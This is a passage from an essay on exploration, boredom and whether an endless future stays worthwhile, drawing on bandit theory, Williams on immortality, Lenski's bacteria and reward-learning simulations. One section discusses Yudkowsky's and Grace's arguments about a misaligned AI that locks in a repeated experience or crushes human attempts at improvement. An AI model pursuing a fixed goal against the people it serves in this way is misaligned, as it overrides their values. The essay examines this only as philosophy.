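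I = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.0444

and 1/I is about 22.5. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the gambler should try the worse machine roughly 311 times in a million pulls. Each of those pulls costs a tenth of a payout on average, for a total loss of about 31 payouts out of 900,000.

Lai and Robbins also found a rule that explores no more than this. For each machine, the gambler works out how good it could plausibly be, given its results so far. They stay with the machine that has done best unless another could plausibly be as good. As the number of pulls grows, the gambler demands more certainty before ruling a machine out, so they eventually try a neglected machine again. These tries never stop, but they become very rare. Between the millionth pull and the ten-millionth, the gambler needs to make only about 52 more of them. These tries are also not novel in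 any interesting sense, since the gambler has already pulled the same machine hundreds of times.

Machines with similar payout rates need more checking. If the worse machine paid out 89% of the time, the same formula would require trying it about 25,600 times in a million pulls, although each try would reduce the average payout very little. Even then, the share of pulls used for exploration shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

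Lai and Robbins assumed that the payoffs never change and that the number of machines is finite. If the casino replaced both machines after every thousand pulls, the gambler would have to start learning again each time. If each new pair paid 80% and 90%, the formula would give about 156 tries of the worse machine in every thousand pulls, for ever, though it is only a rough guide for such short runs. Exploration need not dwindle in a world that keeps changing, because old information goes out of date.

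An unlimited supply of options makes less difference than one might expect if there is a ceiling on how good they can be. Suppose that each new option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and that one try reveals its value. If the best option so far is worth x, another try loses about half a unit once and brings an expected gain of (1 − x)²/2 in every later period. With a million periods left, the loss and the total expected gain are equal when x is about 0.999, and finding an option that good takes about a thousand tries. The search therefore takes up only about a thousandth of the time, even though new options never run out, and the share would be smaller still with more periods.

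Without a ceiling on how good the options can get, the search may never end. Suppose that each try takes one period and has a 1% chance of making the best option 1% better. Then another try is worthwhile if more than 10,000 periods remain. In an endless future that is always true, so a civilisation that followed this reasoning would search in every period and never enjoy anything it found, which is much the same thing Herzen complained about. There is no stable optimum here, or even a best path, because it would always be better to stop searching at a later date.

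### A mind without boredom

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, uses exploration and exploitation to argue that a powerful mind could produce a future we would find worthless. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, and spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses whatever scores highest on average by its own fixed measure. Yudkowsky thinks most possible agents of this kind would explore a limited amount and then spend most of their time on the best thing they had found.

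Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that human boredom is not the most efficient way to explore, so such a mind would not have to develop it. He is answering the objection that any agent that keeps doing the same thing will miss better options, so a good optimiser should develop something like boredom whatever its goals are, much as evolution gave it to us. He pictures an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it puts a lot of resources into looking for better methods. As its discoveries become less valuable, it searches less and uses the best method it knows over and over. People, by contrast, want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they are using birth control.

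The bandit result supports Yudkowsky if the world is stable and there is a limit to how good things can get. His opponents are right that an agent in a changing world would have to keep exploring, but it would explore only where that served its goal. A machine built to mine gold would keep prospecting for new seams, but its goal would still be gold. The mind that replays one experience might have to invent new ways of powering the replay as its stars burned out. Its activities would then be open-ended even though its experiences stayed fixed. Yudkowsky imagines an alien civilisation playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game while machines without consciousness search for a better one.

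Good exploration is therefore a poor substitute for valuing novelty. Yudkowsky relies on our already disliking the replay when he treats it as a disaster. Someone who holds the total view and thinks that repetition loses no value would say that the mind had found the optimum and was right to stay there. Yudkowsky answers that a dislike of repetition is part of what humans value, and that it won't come from any standard outside minds like ours. One commenter doubted that he had described humans in general, since some people will play the same racing game thousands of times with great pleasure while others need each new adventure game as it comes out. If both kinds of people are right about what is good for them, the best future for some people may be a short, repeating cycle.

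The other dispute is about how likely such a mind is. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that leaving out boredom is like drawing a face without a nose. A person trying to list human values might make that kind of mistake, but machines that learn to produce faces from a great many examples almost never omit the nose. Grace expects a machine that learns human values from data to make similarly small errors, whereas Yudkowsky's example concerns a value that drops to zero.

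The second version of the A and B example, in which an immediate repeat loses 50% of its value, gives some idea of what a small error would do. A machine that estimated the loss at 40%, or even at 10%, would still alternate between A and B, so its mistake would do no harm. If it estimated the loss at 4%, it would value a repeated A at 9.6, choose A for ever, and leave us with 5 a period instead of 9.5. So Grace is right that a fairly large error can be harmless, but the damage comes all at once when the error passes a certain point. That point depends on the alternatives. If B were worth only 6, the machine would go wrong as soon as it estimated the loss at less than 20%.

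A machine that learned from our behaviour might make this kind of mistake without leaving anything out, because people eat the same breakfast for years and put up with institutions they dislike. Grace wonders whether a machine might conclude from our inaction that we want things to stay much as they are, and crush any attempt to improve them, though she raises this while explaining that she finds it hard to think of a small error that would be catastrophic. MacAskill thinks the target could be narrow even for a machine that valued novelty, because if variety across lives matters enough, a future full of very different but recognisably human lives might still miss most of what is possible.

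## Whether an endless future runs out of interest

If an experience permanently loses value each time someone repeats it, a civilisation will do well only while it keeps finding new experiences. It might run short because the world contains a limited number, or because its people can take an interest in only a few. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that people would lose interest before they ran out of new experiences, and that anyone who lived forever would eventually find life unbearable.

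Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father tried out an elixir of life on her. She is 342 years old but stopped aging at 42. Another dose would give her three hundred more years, but everything now bores her and leaves her indifferent, so she refuses it and dies. Williams thought the same thing would happen to any of us, not just to someone unusually easy to bore.

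### Keep your character or lose your future

People usually want food and shelter on the assumption that they will go on living, and these desires give them no reason to do so. Someone who wants to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up does have a reason, because death would get in the way. Williams called desires of this sort categorical. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, and Hill (2018), in *In Defence of Inactivity*, both set out his argument in steps. Their versions, put together, come to roughly this:

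1. A person has a reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires.
2. An endless life is worth wanting only if she will be the one living it, and only if it makes sense in the light of what she cares about now.
3. Her character must therefore stay much the same.
4. Only a limited range of activities can matter to a person of one character.
5. In endless time, she will either complete each of these or lose interest in it.
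6. She will therefore run out of categorical desires, and the rest of her life will be tedious.

Williams thought that she could escape the tedium only by developing completely new desires. He argued that this would change her character so much that the future would no longer be hers, and her present self would have no reason to want it.

Pereira and Timmerman use an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan to make the second possibility seem bad. A twenty-year-old will die within five years unless she takes a cure. The cure would give her about sixty more happy years, but she would hate the sports she now plays, love the music she now despises, and lose touch with her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate to take the cure or refuse it.

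The cure changes her all at once, though, and an immortal could change slowly. The philosopher Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the overlapping threads in a rope. Suppose a woman always has ten projects and replaces one of them every decade. After a century none of the original ten is left, but at any given moment she shares nine out of ten with the person she will be ten years later. She always has a reason to live for another decade, even if at thirty she sees no point in being a thousand. Williams requires her to approve of eternity in advance, whereas somebody with a cupboard full of elixir only has to decide about the next dose. (Elina's doses last three centuries, which makes her decision harder.)

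Marya Schechtman, who writes on personal identity, objects that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. Pereira and Timmerman add that the prospect of gradually turning into a political extremist, or someone obsessed with golf, may be even more disturbing than a sudden change. But such gradual change can happen in an ordinary lifetime, and we don't usually conclude that we should die young to avoid it.

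David Benatar, who is pessimistic about life in general, points out that Williams's argument seems to prove too much. Small children have hardly any of the desires they will have as adults. One philosopher wanted to be a professional soccer player when he was a child and had no idea what a philosopher did, but it would be absurd to say that he had no reason to grow up. A defender of Williams has to explain why such a large change is acceptable between the ages of five and forty but not between forty and four hundred. The second half of the dilemma therefore needs a limit on how much a person may change, and nobody has found a good place to set it.

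### Tea, forgetting and new instruments

Other critics accept that character stays constant but deny that tedium follows. John Martin Fischer, the best-known defender of immortality among recent philosophers, distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from those that people can repeat. Someone who has solved a mathematical problem may get little from solving it again. A favourite song becomes tiresome if it plays all day, but it can be as good as ever after a break. Hill goes further and denies that people with nothing left to do must get bored.

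Bostrom makes a similar contrast in a passage from *Deep Utopia* that Scott Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*. A person might learn all they can from Shakespeare in a few decades of study. Tea doesn't offer flashes of insight, but its pleasure renews itself, and "the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday" may be no worse than one a century earlier.

Elina could presumably still have enjoyed a cup of tea, but Williams would say that people want tea while they are alive, and that it doesn't give them a reason to be alive. Fischer's example of friendship is better. He and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin think it would be absurd to say that after a certain number of close relationships, another would add nothing to a person's life. Shelly Kagan disagrees, at least about art. He imagines an immortal who has seen billions of incredible works and finds that the remaining ones are new, but not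 in a way that engages him. Pereira and Timmerman reply that it seems arbitrary to suppose that every desire loses its value after some number of satisfactions. They may be right, but nobody on record has lived much past 122, so neither side has direct evidence.

If Fischer is right, an immortal can live well by rotating through the same pleasures. His reply therefore suits people who want a static future and gives no support to those who think a good life needs endless novelty.

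Forgetting would also let people enjoy again what they had experienced long ago, as Donald Bruckner (2012) argues in *Against the Tedium of Immortality*. A woman who reads one novel a week and forgets each within fifty years needs only about 2,600 novels to last her forever. Belshaw (2015), in *Immortality, Memory and Imagination*, argues that boredom requires a powerful memory. He would be bored by a twentieth performance of *Hamlet* only if he remembered the other nineteen in some detail.

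Roy Perrett finds such a life nauseating. He says that when an immortal who keeps forgetting pursues a goal, either she can never reach it or she has already reached it infinitely many times. This complaint differs from Williams's, because the woman with 2,600 novels is not bored. Perrett objects that she has nothing to show for her reading. Someone who only wanted to enjoy the novels might not mind, but the objection matters more for a scientist, who would have to forget her own discoveries to make them again.

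Bruckner adds that satisfied desires often return after enough time, and that people will keep inventing careers and pastimes. Jeremy Wisnewski had earlier combined these ideas in an example about an immortal who wants to be the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. He succeeds after nearly a million years and has nothing left to live for, but a few hundred years later somebody invents a new instrument and his desire revives.

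Burley (2009), in *Immortality and boredom*, doubts that the musician would find this satisfying. He compares the musician to Gulliver racing the Lilliputians, who train for years but lose to him even though he only walks briskly. An immortal has too great an advantage over mortals to take much pride in outplaying them. This objection applies to the wish to be the best. But Burley grants that people can enjoy mastering an instrument for its own sake, and Wisnewski could remove the competition from the example.

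The gap between instruments is more troublesome, because the musician has no categorical desires during it. If his elixir ran out then, he would have no reason on Williams's view to take more, unless hoping for a new instrument is enough to keep him going. This problem remains even though the gap is proportionally short. Three hundred years in a million is equivalent to about nine days in a life of eighty years, and most people are bored for longer than that. Hunter Steele, whom Burley quotes, argued that a reasonably happy man would gladly accept an eternity that was proportionally no more boring than his life so far.

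In *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa use psychology to question the link between repetition and the kind of boredom that ruins a life. Situational boredom is a response to a particular thing, such as a long meeting, and repetition does tend to cause it. Habitual boredom is a lasting inability to take an interest in anything. They argue that it has other causes, and that people don't develop it simply by satisfying their desires or repeating the same activities. Elina's boredom looks habitual. The psychologists studied people who had lived for decades, not centuries, so their results can't show that immortals would be safe from habitual boredom. But Williams claimed that tedium was unavoidable, so his critics only need to show that some people could avoid it.

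Even if he was right about immortals, his argument would be a weak objection to the settled towns, where people die at about four hundred, only 58 years older than Elina. But a civilisation of mortals will still run out of things that are new to the world if the number of such things is finite.

### Counting states and counting lives

A bounded physical system has a finite number of distinguishable states. This would not be true in classical physics, where one could describe a particle's position ever more precisely. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin divide a region of space into small cells and list the contents of each cell at successive moments, which gives one possible history of the region. In quantum mechanics, histories that are too similar can interfere with each other, and then it makes no sense to treat them as separate alternatives.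 The cells therefore cannot be too small or the moments too close together, so a finite region has only finitely many histories in a finite time. Ten cells, each empty or full at each of ten moments, would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰.

For a brain the number is far larger. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on the number of bits of information, I, that a sphere of radius R and total energy E can hold:

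I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A sphere with the mass of a brain, 1.5 kilograms, and a radius of 6.7 centimetres can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The number of its possible states has about 8 × 10⁴¹ digits, and a machine that printed a billion digits a second would need about 2.5 × 10²⁵ years to write the number down. A civilisation has more room than a brain, but if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, it can only ever reach a finite region. Cosmologists estimate that the number of possible states of that region has at most roughly 10¹²² digits.

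An endless future in a region with finitely many possible states has to repeat some of them again and again. But an exact repeat would not bore anyone more than the original did. If a person's brain returned to an earlier state, she would not remember anything that had happened since, so she would be exactly as interested as she was then. The finite number of states therefore cannot support Williams's argument that an endless life would become boring. It does limit how much can be new to the world, but that is a loss only if such novelty matters even when nobody can tell that it has gone.

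That count is also generous, since most of those states are noise and many of the rest differ by the position of a molecule. A better question is how many noticeably different lives there could be. Adrian Kent makes a version of the argument about lives in *Replication Ethics* (2017), a paper mainly about whether copying an emulated person's life adds value. Suppose that possible lives form a compact space (roughly, that they vary within limits and the space has no missing edges) and that we can measure the distance between any two. Then for any distance, however small, a large enough population must include two lives closer together than that.

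Suppose only ten features of a life matter, each measured from 0 to 1, and two lives are near-duplicates if they differ by at most a tenth on every feature. Dividing each scale into ten gives 10¹⁰ boxes, so among ten billion and one lives, at least two must share a box and be near-duplicates. The United Nations expects more people than that to be alive in the 2080s. But a hundred features would give 10¹⁰⁰ boxes, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so the guarantee of near-duplicates would have no practical importance. Whether the guarantee matters therefore depends mostly on how many features count, and I doubt anyone knows that number.

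A civilisation in the ten-feature world can still produce new kinds of life after two lives match. It runs out only when someone has lived every possible combination of features. Kent acknowledges that a compact space may be a bad model of possible lives, and that the population his argument requires may be larger than the number of humans who could live before the universe ends. He adds that new technology might greatly expand the range of possible lives while leaving the lives that people actually lead much less diverse.

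Bostrom is unsure whether a person who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art. According to Alexander, Bostrom suggests that people who were running out could adjust their standards for what is interesting and attend to finer differences. In the ten-feature example, halving the smallest difference that counts would multiply the number of boxes by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Kent argues that if an exact copy of a life adds no value, a copy in which red sometimes looks a slightly different shade can add very little. If he is right, attending to finer differences increases the number of kinds of life but reduces the value of each new kind.

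### Larger minds

The number of things worth doing may also depend on who is doing them. Yudkowsky's essay *Complex Novelty* (2008) discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has redesigned his own mind so that he finds each new hobby fascinating. Peer has written over three hundred comic operas and contributed to group theory, and is now happily carving table legs, of which he has made 162,329. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, partly because Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he hadn't learned from the others.

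Yudkowsky says learning is fun but "uses up fun", because nobody can have the same stroke of genius twice. Someone solving their first Rubik's Cube may discover that some sequences of moves swap only a few pieces, or that some positions are impossible to reach. A second cube is easier, and even a larger one probably teaches nothing as deep. Clever people learn faster, so it might seem that they should run out of fun sooner, and that they could prevent this by becoming stupid enough to find simple work like making table legs difficult.

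He answers that a chimpanzee can't understand the cube at all. The problems that interest a mind lie between those it finds trivial and those it finds impossible. As the mind grows, some problems become too easy, but others that were impossible become merely very hard. He thinks the supply of interesting problems grows faster than the brain does. The number of problems a mind of size N can represent might grow as 2ᴺ, but he says that even if the interesting ones grew only as N², there would be more than anyone could get through.

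Whether an endless future runs out of interesting problems depends on how fast larger minds solve them. If a mind of size N has N² interesting problems and solves N a year, it will take N years to finish, so larger minds stay interested for longer. If it solves N² a year, every mind finishes in a year, and if it solves N³, larger minds finish sooner. Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees with humans suggests that we have more interesting problems than they do, but two species are not enough to establish how the number of problems or the speed of solving them grows with the size of the mind. He also assumes that minds have no maximum useful size, whereas Egan, on Yudkowsky's reading, believes that humans can already understand anything understandable.

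Yudkowsky also draws some support from mathematics. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer, and the busy beaver problem is to find the most steps that one with a given number of internal states can take before it stops, if it starts with a blank tape. With four states the answer is 107. With five it is 47,176,870, which was only the believed value when Yudkowsky wrote, and which an online collaboration proved in 2024. No single program can work out all the answers, so each larger machine may require some new insight. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and concedes that somebody might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines. There is also a physical difficulty, since these machines have unlimited tape, which a civilisation confined to a finite region would lack.

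One commenter worried about civilisations in particular. If people could copy an insight directly from one brain to another, only insights new to everyone would still take effort, and the universe might not contain enough natural problems for a huge population to share. Inventing artificial ones seemed to this commenter no better than carving table legs. The worry is serious for people who want to discover something first, but less so for those who are happy to work out for themselves what others already know, as most people who solve a Rubik's Cube are.

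Growing a larger mind also brings back Williams's dilemma, since Elina might escape her boredom that way but then care about nothing she cares about now. Yudkowsky sees a different loss, which is that people who keep growing will have to leave each level after exploring only a tiny part of it. He compares this to finishing a computer game without slaying every monster.

### Fixed rules and new patterns

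Bostrom asks what life would be like if people really could develop no further. He thinks we should picture "a living kaleidoscope" rather than a tedious rut. The rules are fixed and the parameters are bounded, but the patterns keep changing, so there is sameness at one level and "inexhaustible richness and novelty at other levels".

The novelty can't be inexhaustible if the parameters are bounded and small enough differences don't count. A kaleidoscope with twenty beads, each in one of ten positions, has 10²⁰ patterns, which would last about three trillion years at one a second. But most viewers would lose interest within an afternoon, because they would have grasped what sort of thing the patterns were. Bostrom needs a kaleidoscope whose later patterns differ from the earlier ones in ways that people care about, and counting patterns can't establish whether one exists.

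In 1988 Richard Lenski began a long-running experiment on bacteria under fixed conditions, starting twelve populations of *E. coli* from almost identical cells. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask with the same small amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then stop growing until the next transfer. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later revive the ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants. They measure fitness as the ratio of the descendants' growth rate to the ancestors' during that competition.

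One might expect the bacteria to adapt to the flask and then stop improving. In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for fitness, w, after t generations:

Levelling off: w = 1 + at/(t + b)

Power law: w = (bt + 1)ᵃ

Each curve has its own fitted values of a and b. The first curve can never rise above 1 + a, while the second, the power law, has no upper limit. The power law fitted better across 50,000 generations. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the earlier data, the power law also predicted the later fitness better, while the other curve underestimated it.

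By then the bacteria were about 1.7 times as fit as their ancestors. But the fitted exponent is only about 0.095, so each doubling of the number of generations raises fitness by about 7%. Extending the curve to 2.5 billion generations gives a fitness of about 4.7. The improvement slows because a helpful mutation helps well-adapted bacteria less, and because competing mutations slow each other's spread.

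Later measurements, up to 60,000 generations, still followed the power law. Benjamin Good and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from all twelve populations and found that new mutations were still spreading. In at least nine of the populations, the bacteria had also split into separate lineages that coexisted for long periods. Although the flasks offered the same conditions every day, the bacteria had developed more than one way of surviving in them, partly because they had become part of one another's environment.

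The power law fits 50,000 generations of data, but it may not hold forever. If the genome kept its present length of about 4.6 million letters, there would be a finite number of possible genomes, and at least one would have the highest possible fitness. The power law would have to fail before fitness passed that maximum. Still, the experiment shows that change need not stop early in a constant environment, which is a reason to doubt that a settled society must soon have nothing left to improve.

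We can learn very little about value from the fitness gains in Lenski's *E. coli* experiment. Fitness here is speed of growth on sugar, and most people would call a civilisation stagnant if its only change was a 7% improvement every time its age doubled. A more interesting change occurred in one population after about 31,500 generations, when some of the bacteria began to eat citrate, which had always been in the flasks but which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. When Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted evolution from frozen samples, only bacteria from later generations evolved this ability again. It therefore apparently depended on earlier mutations, much as Yudkowsky thinks that some insights depend on others. The new food increased the bacteria's numbers, but we cannot learn from bacteria whether it was an improvement in any other way.

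## Whether boredom should be engineered away

A civilisation that was running short of new experiences could alter its people so that familiar ones never bored them. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, alters himself in this way and carves table legs without getting bored. Whether anyone should copy him depends partly on what boredom does for people and partly on whether someone who is never bored can still have a boring life.

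### What boredom does

William James, who helped establish the scientific study of emotion, doubted that boredom was a real emotion, because it lacks the obvious bodily changes that come with fear or anger. Psychologists neglected the subject until recent decades, according to *The Boredom-ADHD Nexus*, a review of research on boredom and attention disorders. They still have no agreed definition. According to *Boredom in Adolescence*, some theories treat boredom as part of human nature or a trait of temperament, and others as a reaction to monotony or a symptom of a disorder. These theorists agree only that boredom is unpleasant and that bored people want something without knowing what.

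*Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* uses a common definition of boredom as wanting to do something meaningful but feeling unable to. A man dozing in a hammock isn't bored, because he doesn't want to do anything. In 2018 the psychologists Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson proposed that boredom can come from a failure of attention or from a lack of meaning. A guard watching a motionless security screen may know that the job matters and still be unable to concentrate on it. Someone playing a phone game may concentrate well but be bored because the game is pointless. A drug that improved concentration would help the guard but not the player.

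Many psychologists think boredom is useful. *Inattention over time-on-task* describes Robert Kurzban and colleagues' view that boredom signals that we are giving up more and more by not doing something else. Suppose the first hour of picking berries is worth 10, the second 6 and the third 3, while an hour of fishing is worth 5. A well-adjusted picker would get bored after two hours and go fishing. In *On the Function of Boredom*, Bench and Lench (2013) similarly argue that boredom pushes people towards new goals once their current one has stopped benefiting them.

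Boredom is a crude signal, though, because it makes people want something different, not necessarily something better. *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* mentions experiments in which people who had looked at pleasant pictures for several minutes preferred to see unpleasant ones, and vice versa. Monotony alone can drive people away. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, people chose repeatedly between an option that always produced the same sound or picture and one that drew on hundreds. Within a few dozen choices, they were avoiding the monotonous option about 80% of the time.

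### People who chose electric shocks

A well-known experiment seems to show that people will hurt themselves to escape monotony. In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) gave 55 students a mild electric shock, and 42 said they would pay to avoid another. Each student then sat alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think and a button that delivered the same shock. Twenty-five pressed it (71% of the men and 26% of the women). Most took only one or two shocks, but one person took 190.

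Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, looked again at the 42 students who would have paid to avoid the shock. Twenty-four never pressed the button. Of the 18 who did, 14 said they were curious about the shock or its effects, and only four mentioned boredom. Twelve of the 18 had spent the time on pleasant thoughts, such as friends or beach holidays, so they had little to escape from.

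Later experiments support the curiosity explanation. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, tested 254 people and adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful. In their first experiment, 62 of 70 people shocked themselves, and many chose strong shocks although a mild one was available. In another, one of the buttons did nothing, yet 30 of 34 people took a shock. People who only wanted a distraction from their thoughts could have pressed the harmless button. When the researchers recorded the timing, they found that people pressed most often in the first few minutes, before boredom had much time to build.

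Eder and colleagues tested curiosity more directly by letting people try every shock beforehand. The proportion who then shocked themselves fell from 89% to 80%. They report this drop as statistically significant, but their test appears to treat the 89% as exact. Allowing for chance in both groups, a drop that large would happen about one time in ten even if trying the shocks made no difference. The evidence for curiosity is therefore suggestive and comes mostly from what people did with the other buttons and what they said afterwards. If curiosity is the explanation, people who could no longer feel bored might still explore out of curiosity.

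### Agents that are hard to satisfy

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to ask why people get used to good things and compare what they have with something better. Their agents are simple learning programs that move around a grid looking for food. The designer wants an agent to collect as much food as possible, but can choose what the agent itself treats as a reward:

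reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is 1 on the food square, −1 on a poisoned square and 0 on most others. Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from its move, so the second term falls as the agent gets used to the food, which is habituation. The third term compares r with an aspiration level, ρ. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations and compared the best agents of each kind by their average total of r:

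| World | Food only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in one place | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped everywhere because it made agents explore. An agent with a high aspiration level rates each empty square it visits below that level, so it prefers squares it hasn't tried. Habituation alone made little difference until the food moved.

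Its benefit there comes from lowering the value an agent places on what it already has. The agents discount future rewards by 1% per step, so an agent that simply wants food comes to value the food square at 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. With an aspiration level of 0.95, a comparing agent values it at only 5, and one that also habituates values it at about 1.04. Suppose the food moves and each agent stays on the empty square, correcting a tenth of its error at every step. The agent that simply wants food takes almost 700 steps to halve its estimate of the square's value. The comparing agent's estimate reaches zero in about 50 steps, and the habituating agent's in seven. Agents that had valued the old food less found the new food sooner.

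Agents that weighted habituation very heavily collected less food in the changing world and were also the least satisfied. Aspirations could be too high as well. On a larger grid where food was scarce, some comparing agents took three steps to reach food that was one step away, because eating sent them back to the start, which they had come to rate very badly after many disappointing visits. Adding habituation fixed this, because an agent that expects a bad square is less disappointed by it.

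In some worlds, dissatisfaction didn't help agents earn more. When ten options were nearly equally good, agents that compared and agents that didn't both earned about 4,790 over 5,000 choices, but the comparing agents' own rewards were much lower. In a different test with more distinct options, a standard statistical rule that favours options that could plausibly be the best earned 4,876, while the best comparing agent earned 4,796. The rule has no aspiration level to fall short of, so in this test a better way of exploring made dissatisfaction unnecessary. Comparing agents beat the rule after the options suddenly changed, but that version of the rule is designed for options that never change.

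Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's reward as its happiness only for illustration. They also do not model boredom itself, which involves more than getting used to food.

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) added a kind of pain to the simulation. Their agents infer from a run of disappointing rewards how likely they are to be in pain, and subtract this from their reward. "Normal" pain usually passes quickly, while "chronic" pain tends to persist. When the food moved, the best habituating agent with chronic pain collected about 4,215 units of food, and the best one with normal pain collected about 3,814. But the chronic agent's lifetime wellbeing was negative, while the normal agent's was positive. When the food stayed put, both collected about 2,295. A designer who cared about the agents would therefore choose normal pain, even though it reduced the food collected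 by about a tenth when the food moved.

### Keeping the signal without the suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce thinks we should be able to stay motivated without suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering and replace it with "gradients of bliss". People would still feel better or worse depending on what happened to them, but even their worst moments would be wonderful by our standards. The berry picker would begin in ecstasy and be only delighted by the third hour, and that drop in enjoyment would still be a reason to go fishing.

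The simulated agents show that this is at least coherent. Take a comparing agent with an aspiration level of 0.95, in a world without poison. It gets −0.95 on an empty square and 0.05 on the food. Now add 1 to every reward and 100 to every estimate it starts with. If Q is its estimate for a move and Q′ its best estimate for the next one, the error from which it learns becomes:

(r + 1) + 0.99(Q′ + 100) − (Q + 100) = r + 0.99Q′ − Q

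This is the same error as before, so the agent learns and chooses exactly as it did, but its rewards are now 0.05 and 1.05. All the disappointment has gone and none of the exploration has. (Dubey and colleagues concluded from their own tests that optimistic starting estimates could not replace comparison, but the match is exact when the estimates rise by this amount.)

It is less clear that the altered agent would be happier. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites a gambling experiment in which people's reported happiness depended strongly on whether recent outcomes were better or worse than they expected. If feelings consist of such surprises, Pearce's change would not affect them, because it leaves all the surprises the same. Pearce can reply that some people are cheerful nearly all their lives and still respond to good and bad news. These people are evidence that overall mood can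 rise without dulling the response to events, though not that it can rise as far as he wants.

Gershman also suggests how a mind could lose interest in things without suffering. His hypothetical agent chooses its own goals and scores each one by how much better it would turn out than the agent now expects. A goal it has mastered scores zero, because the agent already knows how good it is. The agent then moves on because another goal scores higher, without the old one having to become unpleasant. Gershman asks what would stop an agent that picks its own rewards from making everything infinitely rewarding and entering "perpetual bliss". He answers that in nature, a creature that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not live long. A civilisation that had removed such dangers would need another safeguard against perpetual bliss.

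An off switch for dissatisfaction carries a different risk from Pearce's gradients. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three needs that grew over time. The agents were rewarded for relieving these needs by exploring, picking up a key and opening a door, which were all steps towards a goal with its own reward. Without a switch, agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs. When they could also reset their needs directly, they learned it in only two, even though using the switch once or twice and still reaching the goal would have brought about twice as much reward. The agents had failed to learn what else was worth doing. A small penalty for each use of the switch fixed this problem in all 20 runs. Metoyer makes no claim about evolved minds, but if people are at all similar, the switch would be most dangerous for children, and much less so for adults who already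 knew what they cared about.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom expects that a technologically mature civilisation could turn off the feeling of boredom. People would then have to ask whether their lives deserved interest, rather than whether they felt it. These questions can have different answers, since a student can be bored by a brilliant lecture and a man with a rewired brain can be fascinated by a blank wall. Someone who thinks interest is only a feeling will say the man has no problem, while someone who thinks the wall doesn't deserve his interest will say the rewiring has hidden the problem from him.

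### What fun theory would keep

Yudkowsky wants to keep more of boredom than the signal Pearce would keep. He ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the few human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. In *Fun Theory*, a series of essays that includes *In Praise of Boredom*, he asks how much fun the universe contains, whether we would ever run out of it, and whether we could be having more. He treats these questions as part of working out what a mind that could redesign itself should want.

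He expects that evolution tied human boredom to rough cues such as predictability and effort, so he doesn't defend the feeling exactly as we have it. He thinks that in the long run boredom should apply to some levels of activity and not others. Nobody should tire of low-level operations such as breathing, which support everything else and leave little room for variation, or of the most general ones, such as learning from evidence or caring about other minds. A scientist who got bored with changing her beliefs to fit the facts, and began believing whatever she read on an internet forum, would have gained the wrong kind of novelty. We should look for new things at the levels in between, where we choose games, theories and pieces of music. These new things also have to differ in a way that lets us learn something, so changing the colours in a video game doesn't count.

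Yudkowsky uses the example of a conscious chess program to illustrate the danger of boredom at the wrong level. The program enjoys every game because the opponents and positions keep changing. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and sees itself performing the same few operations over and over. He admits to a small fear that understanding intelligence completely would bore him in the same way. As a remedy, he suggests that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt such operations from boredom, or stop noticing them.

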